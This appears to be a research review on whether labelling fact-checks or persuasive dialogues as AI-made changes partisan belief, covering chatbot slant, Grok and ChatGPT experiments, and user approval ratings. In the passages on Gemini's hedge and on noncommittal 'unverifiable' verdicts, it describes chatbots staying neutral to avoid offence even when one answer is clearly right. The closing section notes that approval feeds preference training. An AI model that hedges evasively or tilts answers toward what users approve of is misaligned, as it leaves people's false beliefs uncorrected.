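Unlike most news stories, fact-checks tell readers that they are wrong. Myojung Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a social media post with misinformation about either Democrats or Republicans, followed by a fact-check correcting it. A label credited the fact-check to human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or human experts working with an AI. A correction of a false story about Democrats is congenial to Democrats and uncongenial to Republicans, so the researchers could measure how much each label changed the gap between responses to congenial and uncongenial corrections.

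According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people generally found the fact-check less credible when it defended the other party. This gap shrank significantly under the AI and crowd labels but remained under the other two labels. *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang, 2023) found the same for fact-checks about the pandemic. Ratings were less partisan when the label credited an AI or a consensus of users than when it credited human experts.

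The machine heuristic does not easily explain the results for crowds, because a crowd is made up of people. The AI label may have helped by removing the experts, whom many partisans suspect of taking sides, rather than by adding a machine. The partisan gap persisted when the label credited both experts and an AI, which supports this reading.

Chung and colleagues found that human experts were the most trusted source overall, so the AI label could have narrowed the gap by making the welcome fact-check less convincing. A smaller gap therefore does not show that people found the unwelcome one more credible.

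A reader could respond this way without any motivated reasoning. Suppose she thinks a claim that helps her party is 50% likely to be true. She believes that 70% of experts are honest and right 90% of the time, and that the other 30% call every such claim false. By her estimate, the chance that an expert calls the claim false is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93 if it is false and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37 if it is true. If an expert says the claim is false, her belief that it is false therefore rises to 0.93 / 1.30, or about 72%. If an expert says the claim is true, she knows that the expert is honest, and her belief that it is true rises to 90%.

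Now suppose she thinks an AI is nonpartisan but right only 72% of the time. Whichever verdict it gives, she will be 72% confident in it. She treats the AI's verdicts more evenly than the experts', but only because a welcome verdict persuades her less when it comes from the AI. An unwelcome verdict from the AI is no more persuasive than one from the experts.

Some evidence suggests that an AI label can also improve people's ratings of verdicts they dislike. Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, compared fact-checks credited to an AI with ones credited to human scientists. The fact-checks refuted false posts that accused a political party of misconduct over climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19, for example by hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, people were more likely to call the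 AI's fact-check objective, balanced and trustworthy, even when it defended the opposing party. They also had less trust in a false story that suited their side after an AI had refuted it. The university adds that AI fact-checks may not be able to change minds directly.

### Belief and behaviour

The most direct evidence on belief comes from Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*. In three experiments with 3,978 people, they presented fact-checks as the work of humans or as involving AI, which had supposedly either written the fact-check or only retrieved one written by a human. The fact-checks still helped people tell true from false when they knew about the AI, even if they hadn't viewed AI favourably beforehand. In some cases, knowing about the AI made Republicans think the fact-check was less politically biased. But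 neither the human nor the AI fact-checks significantly changed how people felt about the politicians involved.

Some Republicans therefore approved more of a fact-check that involved AI, but the label does not seem to be why fact-checks were persuasive. This fits the general pattern that a source's identity affects what people say about the source more than what they learn from it.

*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) is more favourable to AI. Most of the fact-checks in the study contradicted Trump and were therefore unwelcome to the Republican participants. The paper reports that labels from professional fact-checkers barely reduced engagement with the false posts. AI labels did reduce it, and they outperformed the professional labels in every version of the analysis. Community Notes, which are written by ordinary users, outperformed the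 professional labels only in the main version.

The effects were small, with engagement falling by 1.8 percentage points across all types of label. The main analysis covered 1,209 people and left out those who never engaged with any post. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased, but the experiment did not test that explanation. It also included no Democrats, so it cannot show whether AI labels work more evenly across parties. A 2020 experiment that Hegemann cites found the opposite effect, with AI labels making Republicans more likely to share false information.

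CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* reports that AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. In the study, Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal showed 370 social media users in the United States and Britain posts on subjects such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. Some posts carried a fact-check by an AI, some carried one by a human, and some had none. Conservatives responded about equally to both kinds of fact-check and paid more attention to the reputation of the outlet that published the story.

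This does not directly contradict Hegemann, because one study measured belief and the other measured engagement, and conservatives in the smaller study did not reject the AI. But together the two studies make it hard to claim that an AI label has an advantage with conservatives, or with any one side.

Research on which fact-checkers people follow is similarly mixed. In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), people judging true news followed labels credited to an AI more often than those credited to any other fact-checker, but the fact-checker's identity explained less than 1% of the variation in whether people followed a label. Lee cites an experiment by Jia and Lee in which people thought labels from professional fact-checkers or journalists were more effective than those from algorithms.

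### Verdicts that come with other cues

Real chatbots usually cite news outlets along with their verdicts, and readers may have opinions about those outlets. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans a piece of partisan misinformation and an AI's verdict on it. The AI cited a source that shared the participant's politics, a source with opposing politics, or a third party.

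People's opinions of the verdict and of the AI still depended on whether the fake news suited their side. The cited source mattered particularly when the AI debunked fake news that favoured the reader's side, and the correction was more effective if the source was also from that side. A Trump voter might therefore more readily accept that crime has fallen if the chatbot cites Fox News than if it cites the New York Times.

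Berinsky found a similar advantage when a Republican senator dismissed the death-panel rumour. Like the senator, the outlet is speaking against its own side. Readers still took into account the politics of the people behind the evidence when the verdict had an AI label.

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, while others saw a label from Ground News, a service that classifies the political bias of news coverage. The bias labels raised ratings much more for headlines that matched the reader's politics than for those that did not. In the ChatGPT group, ratings differed less between parties.

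That may have little to do with the AI. A label such as "inaccurate" gives information about whether a headline is true, whereas "leans left" mainly indicates its political side. To isolate the AI's effect, the researchers would have needed to tell some participants that ChatGPT's assessments came from a person. Even in the ChatGPT group, people were nearly twice as willing to share a headline rated "somewhat accurate" if it suited their own political side.

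In one small experiment, people's judgements were more partisan when they saw an AI's verdicts. For *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi asked 76 people at an Italian university laboratory to classify 30 news items as true or false, with a chance to earn €5 for a correct answer. For the last ten items, they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the item was true. The estimates came from Grok, but participants knew only that an AI had made them and had no information about its track record.

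Accuracy was 82% in the first round of ten items, 84% in the second and 80% in the last, so the AI's estimates did not noticeably help. When the wrong answer fit their politics, people with the strongest political positions were more likely to choose it than people with none, by about 6 percentage points in the first round and about 15 in the last. They may have become more suspicious in general once AI was involved, and directed most of that suspicion at true news they disliked.

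The experiment cannot show that the AI caused this. Everyone saw the estimates in the final round, and each round used different news items, so the final items may have been more divisive. No group saw the same percentages credited to a human. Manghi also found that people tended to disregard estimates near 50%, whether or not the estimates suited their politics, which is sensible because such estimates give little information.

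### When the AI's answers were poor

The effect of an AI's verdicts also depends on how accurate they are. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version that could not look up recent news. They showed 2,159 Americans 20 true and 20 false headlines, balanced between the parties. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the false headlines and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. But it confirmed only three of the true headlines, called four false and gave uncertain verdicts on 13.

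Participants who saw ChatGPT's answers were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than those who saw no fact-checks. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed few of the true headlines, so it could do little to increase belief in them.

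People's beliefs changed in response to ChatGPT's verdicts. When it wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When its verdict on a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because people expected a flat denial if the story were false. DeVerna and colleagues found little evidence that these effects depended on whether the headline suited the reader's party. The experiment therefore shows that the fact-checks failed even though people were willing to follow an AI.

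This result is now out of date. He and colleagues tested chatbots in 2026 that drew on news outlets, and the chatbots' correct verdicts improved discernment among both liberals and conservatives. The 2024 comparison with human fact-checks also did not isolate the effect of the AI label, because the two groups read different texts.

### Conversations that change firm beliefs

If neutrality makes an AI persuasive, it should matter most to people who distrust human authorities. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, rated their confidence in it, and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to change their mind. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there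 two months later.

The model could address the specific evidence each person found convincing. If an oddity in the bullet's path had convinced someone that the government killed John F. Kennedy, the model could explain the bullet's path, while a general article might discuss something else. According to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a later check of a sample of the AI's arguments found that 99% were true. Nieman Lab reports that the conversations worked even on people who strongly distrusted AI, which is hard to explain if the AI's appeal depends on a reputation for objectivity. In *Just the facts*, a further experiment with 1,297 people, the conversations still worked after most of the changes researchers made to them.

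These experiments did not vary who people thought they were talking to, but Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) did, in a study of 955 people titled *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. The researchers told some participants that they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an "expert". Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which wrote in a more human style for half of each group. Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 among people who discussed a conspiracy theory, and by about 5 among those who discussed another belief that most experts reject. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

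The label "expert" did not explicitly identify the partner as human. In comments afterwards, 45% of people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. The results were similar without the people who had suspected an AI, although excluding people based on what they say afterwards can distort a comparison.

People may also see an expert as more knowledgeable but less neutral than an AI, and these differences could cancel out, as in the example of the reader who reached 72% with either source. *Artificial Influence* separates these effects better because its 1,690 participants all talked to ChatGPT, but some believed they were talking to an expert or to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. The conversations reduced people's certainty in false or unsupported beliefs under every label, and 29% of participants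 switched to the accurate view. The expert label worked significantly better than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label did not. People who thought AI was especially objective were no more responsive to it.

In one recent experiment, the AI label made the conversation less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people in the United States and Britain who held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19. Those who knew they were discussing their belief with an AI became 7 points less confident in it. Confidence fell by about 13 points among those who had the same kind of conversation with the same model but thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. In a control group that chatted about the fire department, confidence hardly changed.

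Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, though the researchers had expected the reverse. They also rated it as more threatening to their freedom and self-image. Differences in perceived neutrality could account for about two-thirds of the gap in persuasion between the labels. Seeming neutral may therefore help to persuade people, as the machine heuristic implies, but the AI label did not make the chatbot seem neutral. However, the researchers measured neutrality after the conversation, so people may have called the chatbot biased because it had failed to convince them.

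The human label may also have worked less well than it appears. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in that group. If those 87 had not changed their beliefs, including them would reduce the average fall from 13 points to about 9, only slightly more than under the AI label. If they had responded as people in the AI group did, the average fall would be about 11 points.

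In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The message was labeled as the work of an expert AI or a human expert, or had no label. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages shifted support by 9.7 percentage points on average and that the label had no significant effect, though 92% of participants said they believed the label. The researchers had deliberately chosen policies that do not divide the parties sharply, so people had little reason to want a neutral source.

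*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* summarizes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. It found that AI and human sources were equally able to influence attitudes and behaviour, though AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading article affected people's reasoning whether they thought an AI or a human had written it.

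The conversations changed beliefs under every label, including labels that people found less neutral, so the arguments themselves seem to account for most of the effect. A human speaker's identity can matter just as little. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, counterarguments based on evidence did more than emotional ones to make people open to other views. Whether the speaker belonged to their own party or the opposing one made no significant difference.

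### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Chung and Moon's experiments compared ratings of welcome and unwelcome fact-checks and found a smaller gap under an AI label. In the conspiracy experiments, every participant heard arguments against their own belief, so the results show how an AI label affects unwelcome messages but not how it changes the gap. Both sets of results can be true if an AI label makes welcome verdicts less convincing and leaves unwelcome ones about as persuasive as before. A full test would measure belief change for welcome and unwelcome verdicts under both labels, which no experiment described here has done.

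Whether an AI seems neutral also depends on the human it is compared with. It may look impartial beside a government scientist in the middle of a pandemic but not beside a friendly student. Expertise alone cannot explain the results, though, because Ballot's participants responded better to students and trainees than to an AI. In *Artificial Influence*, the ordinary person had already disagreed with the participant and did no better than ChatGPT.

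Ballot and colleagues suggest that source labels matter more for health, because people care more about the subject and are wary of medical advice from machines. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it. But the topic cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI label reduced partisan bias in the 2023 experiment by Moon and colleagues, which was about COVID-19.

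Attitudes toward AI have probably changed as well. Ballot and colleagues point to disappointing experiences with chatbots, and to more news about their mistakes and their power to manipulate. But the label worked better on Republicans in Hegemann's 2025 experiment than in the 2020 one, the opposite of what we would expect if people had simply become more suspicious of AI each year.

The experiments also used "AI" to mean very different things. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, an "AI fact-checker" probably suggested an unseen program that scanned posts and attached warnings. Manghi's participants saw a percentage from an AI with no stated record, while the label in the study by Gallegos and colleagues described an expert model trained in American policy. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI argued with participants for several rounds to try to change their minds. Ballot and colleagues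 had also rewritten its replies to sound human, which made them less polite. People may be quite willing to see a machine as an impartial judge, but less so when it is arguing with them.

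## When the chatbot itself is seen as partisan

Experiments that use the plain "AI" label leave out whose chatbot it is, which most users know. A Trump voter may have heard Trump complain about "woke AI", and a Democrat may know that Elon Musk owns Grok. Either might then treat the chatbot more like a newspaper from the other side than an impartial machine.

Perceived slant is the political lean that readers see in a source, whatever its actual lean. Readers can infer a chatbot's slant from what it writes or from what they have heard about the company behind it, and these sometimes suggest different leans.

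### How answers look without a name

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how slanted AI models' answers seem to readers who don't know which model wrote them. They put 30 political questions to 24 models, and 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, making 180,126 judgements. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning toward Democratic views.

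*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but that Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, which were close to neutral. Models from Musk's xAI seemed the second most slanted. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, Grok's answers seemed the most left-leaning of all.

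Democrats and Republicans both thought the models leaned left, though Democrats saw less of a lean, so both were probably reacting to something in the text. The hostile media effect cannot fully explain this result. If each party had seen the answers as slanted against it, Democrats would have thought the models leaned right.

However, the questions were mostly about values. On the death penalty, a model from Alibaba recommended abolition because human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families. A reader can call that answer left-leaning without disputing any fact in it. The study does not show whether people see the same slant in a factual verdict such as "crime has fallen", although Hall suspects that even a chatbot that sticks to the facts could seem biased.

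The researchers also tried instructing the models to be neutral. The answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and readers, especially Republicans, saw less slant in them. A neutral answer is sensible for a question about the death penalty, but it can go wrong when one answer is clearly right. Hall recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini, asked whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society, left it to each person to decide. If a chatbot told the Trump voter that opinions differ about crime in Washington, she might think it was fair, but it wouldn't correct her mistake.

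### Different slants for different users

In 2025 nearly all the major models seemed to lean left, and a 2026 Washington Post test of six models still found a left lean on most political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that even Grok skewed left more often than not, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch story. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Grok's searches often turned up conservative sources, including a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. OpenAI objected that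 the researchers had used a developer tool to reach its model, and that ChatGPT users get different answers.

Ordinary users rarely get such blunt advice. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms. They asked each question twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers about how to vote.

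However, switching memory on moved the answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. That is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale of slant, so few users would notice. These results are preliminary. Two AI judges rated the answers, and Hall and his colleagues have found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from people's. But if the result holds, a Democrat and a Republican who both use ChatGPT with memory on will tend to get answers that slant slightly differently.

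Most people never run such tests, and probably learn what to think of a chatbot from politicians and the news. In July 2025 Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. On the left, a "QuitGPT" campaign has urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. In *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption*, Chen, Deng and Ahmed (2026) found that people who saw language models as a threat trusted ChatGPT less for political information. This link was stronger among liberals than conservatives.

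These reputations can change quickly. In a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

### Grok and Perplexity under their own names

In 2025, users of X could choose between Grok, which Republicans favoured for fact-checks, and Perplexity, which Democrats favoured. *@Grok Is This True?* also found that users from both parties were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans, and that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Republicans who use Grok therefore seem to expose themselves to a fair number of unwelcome verdicts.

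The choice of bot can also change the verdict. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

The researchers have since revised their estimate of Grok's accuracy. *Fact-check?* describes a September 2026 version that used 188 posts instead of 100. Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

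In a survey experiment, Renault and his colleagues tested how 1,592 Americans responded to the bots' verdicts. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. When the researchers disclosed which bot had written a fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

Grok's name seems to have divided people. Readers who did not know which answers were Grok's found them left-leaning, yet Republicans are the ones who favour Grok on X. A chatbot's partisan reputation can therefore be the opposite of the slant readers see in its answers. Perplexity is less closely tied to a political figure, which may be why its name did not divide people.

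A partisan split like this could arise because the bot's name reassures Republicans, puts off Democrats, or both. Naming the bot would make its fact-checks more effective overall if the name only reassured Republicans, and less effective if it only put off Democrats.

### A warning that ChatGPT is on the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested directly whether a chatbot persuades people less when it has a reputation for being hostile to their side. In December 2025 and January 2026 they asked Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, including that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen and that tax cuts pay for themselves. Of the 2,414 people they first surveyed, 93% held at least one of these beliefs.

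Each person in the main experiment then discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers had told the model, GPT-4.1, to win people over to the economists' view without making up evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A second group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts.
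- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the other side of politics, which could lead to "subtle biases" against their own views.
- A fourth group read the same warning along with facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him with Trump.

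Participants rated their agreement with the false belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 among people who had read the shorter partisan warning, and 0.86 among those who had also read about Altman. The fuller warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. It also lowered the share who abandoned the belief completely from 34.4% to 22.1%.

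The general warning that AI can be biased made almost no difference. People became more resistant when they were told the bias was against their own party, and the details about Altman added little to that effect.

The fuller warning may have reduced ChatGPT's effect by more than 28%. The researchers chose people because they agreed with a false belief, and some of them would probably have given a lower rating the second time without any conversation. The experiment did not measure that drop, because all four groups talked to ChatGPT about their belief. If that drop was 0.2 points, the conversation itself lowered agreement by 1.00 point in the control group and by 0.66 points in the group with the fuller warning, which is 34% less.

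This fits the prediction that a partisan reputation shrinks a verdict's effect without reversing it. Even slight distrust would shrink it noticeably. Ann, the unmotivated reader in the earlier example, would have changed her belief about 30% less if she had expected the checker to be right 65% of the time instead of 70%.

In the transcripts, people who had read the fuller warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, and they showed little sign of having stopped paying attention or of dismissing it out of hand. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best. But it could also be reasonable, since a fair-minded juror would question a witness more closely after learning that he was a friend of the defendant.

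Other results make it unlikely that people were simply defending their party's positions. The warnings still worked when the false belief went against the party line, as when a Republican favoured rent control. They did not have a significantly greater effect on strong partisans or on people who especially disliked the other party. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because the warning was newer to Democrats, since Republicans in the control group were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

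People who saw the fuller warning also rated ChatGPT 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A reputation for hostility could therefore do more damage over time than in a single conversation, because people may stop asking AI to challenge their views.

### A left bot and a right bot

He and colleagues went further than a warning by using chatbots that actually leaned left or right. Both used GPT 5.1, with instructions to express their side's principles and live web search limited to that side's news outlets. Each answer had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite at least three sources from that side, plus one or two fact-checkers, such as Snopes or Reuters, if possible.

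The researchers listed some of the outlets each bot would use, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for one and Breitbart and Fox News for the other, but did not tell participants that the bots had a political lean. During the conversation, a blue or red badge marked each source's political side.

In the first of the two studies, 412 people used both bots, in random order, to check four headlines each. Both bots were persuasive. Trust rose slightly more for true headlines if the bot's side matched the participant's, but the match made no significant difference for false ones.

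Participants also placed themselves and each bot on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. For true headlines, He and colleagues' estimates imply that each extra point of distance between a person and the bot changed the gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051·*H*

where *H* is how far the headline was from the person's own politics. If *H* is about 2, the bot's lean makes no difference. If *H* is 4, as when a liberal checks a story that clearly helps conservatives, each point of distance from the bot reduces the gain by about 0.1. A bot that seemed three points further away would then raise her trust by 0.3 points less. The average gain was 0.93 points, so this is a substantial discount.

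The pattern appeared only when a bot that seemed politically distant confirmed a true story that the reader would rather not believe. It did not appear for false headlines, or in the second study, where people chose their own bot and few of them used one they saw as distant.

When both groups are compared with moderates, politics affected conservatives' choice of bot in that study more than liberals'. Although 88.8% of liberals and only 64.2% of conservatives picked the bot from their own side, 75.4% of moderates also chose the left bot. Many people without a strong side apparently preferred the outlets on its list, perhaps because they thought them more reliable or had heard of more of them. Liberals were 13 percentage points more likely than moderates to choose the left bot, and conservatives were 40 points less likely.

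The choice did little to reduce their accuracy. The right bot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left bot, and the two were closer on false ones. The bots might have differed much more if they had not been instructed to cite fact-checkers.

### When the verdict is wrong

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict changed people's trust in it nearly as much as a correct one. In the second study, trust in true headlines rose by 1.09 points after a correct verdict and fell by 1.02 after a wrong one, almost the same as in the first study. Trust in false headlines fell by 0.85 points after a correct verdict and rose by 0.27 after a wrong one. People may have sensed that a false story was suspicious even when the chatbot called it true. DeVerna and colleagues also found that people believed true headlines less after an early version of ChatGPT had wrongly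 called them false.

A bot's value therefore depends heavily on how often it is right. Using the figures from the first study, and leaving aside verdicts of "unverifiable", the average change in trust in true headlines is

0.93·*p* − 0.96·(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of them that the bot labels correctly. If the bot is right 90% of the time, trust rises by 0.74 points. If it is right 55% of the time, trust rises by only 0.08, and below about 51% the bot does harm. This is a rough guide, because bots probably make most of their mistakes on unusually difficult headlines, where people are also easier to mislead.

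When a bot called a true headline unverifiable, trust in the headline fell by 0.63 points in the first study but rose by 0.19 in the second. Trust in false headlines that the bot called unverifiable fell in both studies. A chatbot that stays noncommittal to avoid offending anyone could therefore make people doubt things that are true.

People could limit the damage by trusting wrong verdicts less than correct ones, but they would need to know which were wrong. The bot's political lean is a poor guide, since both bots were usually right. A conservative who ignored everything from the left-leaning bot would have avoided some mistakes but lost many more correct answers.

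### Why the warning mattered more than the lean

A few sentences warning of bias made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, yet a bot with a partisan persona and partisan sources worked almost as well on its opponents as on its supporters. The two studies may have found effects of similar size, though they used different measures, so the comparison is only approximate. DiGiuseppe and Robison's fuller warning had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations on people's beliefs. If changes in trust follow a bell curve, a bot that shared the user's politics had an advantage of about 0.2 standard deviations for true headlines, which He and colleagues call negligible.

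The results for false claims are harder to reconcile. The warning made ChatGPT less successful at talking people out of false beliefs, but the left and right bots lowered trust in false headlines about equally well for people on either side.

One reason may be that the warning told people what to conclude. Everyone in the partisan warning groups read that ChatGPT might be biased against them, whereas participants in the study by He and colleagues had to infer a bot's lean from a list of outlets and from its answers. Most did so correctly, but some who used a bot from the other side did not experience it as hostile. The difference in how distant the bots seemed was modest. If we compared one rating of a bot from the other side with one of a bot from the participant's own side, the first would seem more distant more often than the second, by 29 percentage points.

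People in the ChatGPT experiment also had more to defend. They had said they held the false belief, and they had probably heard arguments for it over the years. Few of the people checking headlines would have had a settled opinion about a news story from the past six months. But prior confidence alone would not explain much of the difference, because the same small loss of trust would reduce Ann's movement by about 30% and an undecided reader's by 25%. It may matter more that people with a long-held belief have something to say when they argue back.

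The designs also differ in what they can show about cause and effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned the warning and gave ChatGPT the same instructions in every group, so the warning caused the difference. He and colleagues controlled which bot people used, but measured how partisan it seemed only after they had used it. A participant who found a bot convincing might then have decided that it was close to her own politics. This would exaggerate the benefit of a bot that seems to share the user's politics, so it cannot explain why they found so little benefit. But errors in judging a bot's lean could have hidden part of a real effect.

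The most important difference may be that the two bots cited fact-checkers. A conservative who distrusted the left bot could still see that Snopes or Reuters agreed with it. Some conservatives distrust Snopes too, but others may have taken the citation as independent support. The two bots also usually reached the same verdict. In the other experiment, ChatGPT was openly trying to change people's minds and did not have to cite anyone, so people who doubted it had little reason beyond its own arguments to accept its claims.

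This makes it risky to apply the reassuring result to Grok. *Fact-check?* analysed a two-month sample of replies on X and found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. The politics of Grok's owner are also widely known. A direct test would give the partisan warning to people using a bot that cites fact-checkers and to people using one that doesn't.

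### What Grok threads show about acceptance

On X, people can ignore Grok's answer, argue with it in public or never see it. Researchers have collected a very large number of exchanges with Grok, but the exchanges contain almost no evidence about whether anyone believes its verdicts.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025. About 17.8% of the requests asked Grok to verify something, and 12.5% asked it to take part in a debate or support an argument. Nearly 80% of the requests were replies in an existing thread. Grok's answers usually reached only a small audience, so most people who saw a false post probably did not see it corrected.

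Of the users in the sample, 76.8% had asked Grok only once. They may have disliked the answer, or they may have been satisfied and had no further questions. The figure may also overstate how many stopped after one question, because the researchers collected only a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who had asked ten questions could appear in it once.

*Fact-check?* covers 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% of the posts true, so people who doubted a post were about as likely to be told they were wrong as right. The study did not observe whether they accepted the answer. An AI model classified 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or not questions, and those users had presumably already made up their minds.

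*@Grok Is This True?* reports that X users proposed substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived. Some may have found it easier to ask Grok than to write a note, but the researchers do not claim that Grok caused the decline. Even if it did, the decline would not show that users trusted Grok more, because they may have preferred it for its speed.

One small study, *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026), comes closer to observing how people react to a correction. It compared 50 replies in which users corrected a false post in their own words with 50 in which they brought in Grok. Within a day, 36 of the users who wrote their own correction had received a personal attack, compared with none of those who used Grok.

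The gap is striking, but the study counted insults to the person who posted the correction, not changes of belief. People might be more polite about a verdict from Grok without finding it any more convincing. The Grok group also included people who had only asked Grok whether a claim was true, and a question gives an opponent less to attack than an accusation does. The two groups of users may have differed, too, in how aggressively they usually write.

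In some cases, people have called on Grok expecting its support. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which drew more than 6.8 million views. The user insisted the video was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the user then tagged Grok too, and Grok contradicted the claim.

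A platform could learn much more by running its own experiment. X could randomly delay some of Grok's replies, then compare how often people shared or deleted the posts it was asked about. A short survey of the people who asked would show whether they believed the answer, including those who chose Grok because they thought it was on their side.

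## How users rate answers that disagree with them

Chatbot companies seldom learn whether a user believed an answer, but they can more easily find out whether she liked it by asking for a rating or seeing whether she comes back. Developers use such ratings in preference training, so users' approval can shape a chatbot's behaviour even when it is a poor guide to what they believe.

### Political answers for, against and in between

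Stray and colleagues measured approval of AI answers on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as gun control, deportation and school vouchers. They took questions from Reddit posts and collected ordinary answers from five AI models. They also had GPT 5.4 write one answer arguing for each side, and another that gave each side a short paragraph and no verdict. Participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one randomly chosen answer on each. They did not know which model had written it or what instructions the model was given.

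The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

| Answer | Readers on the conservative side | Readers on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

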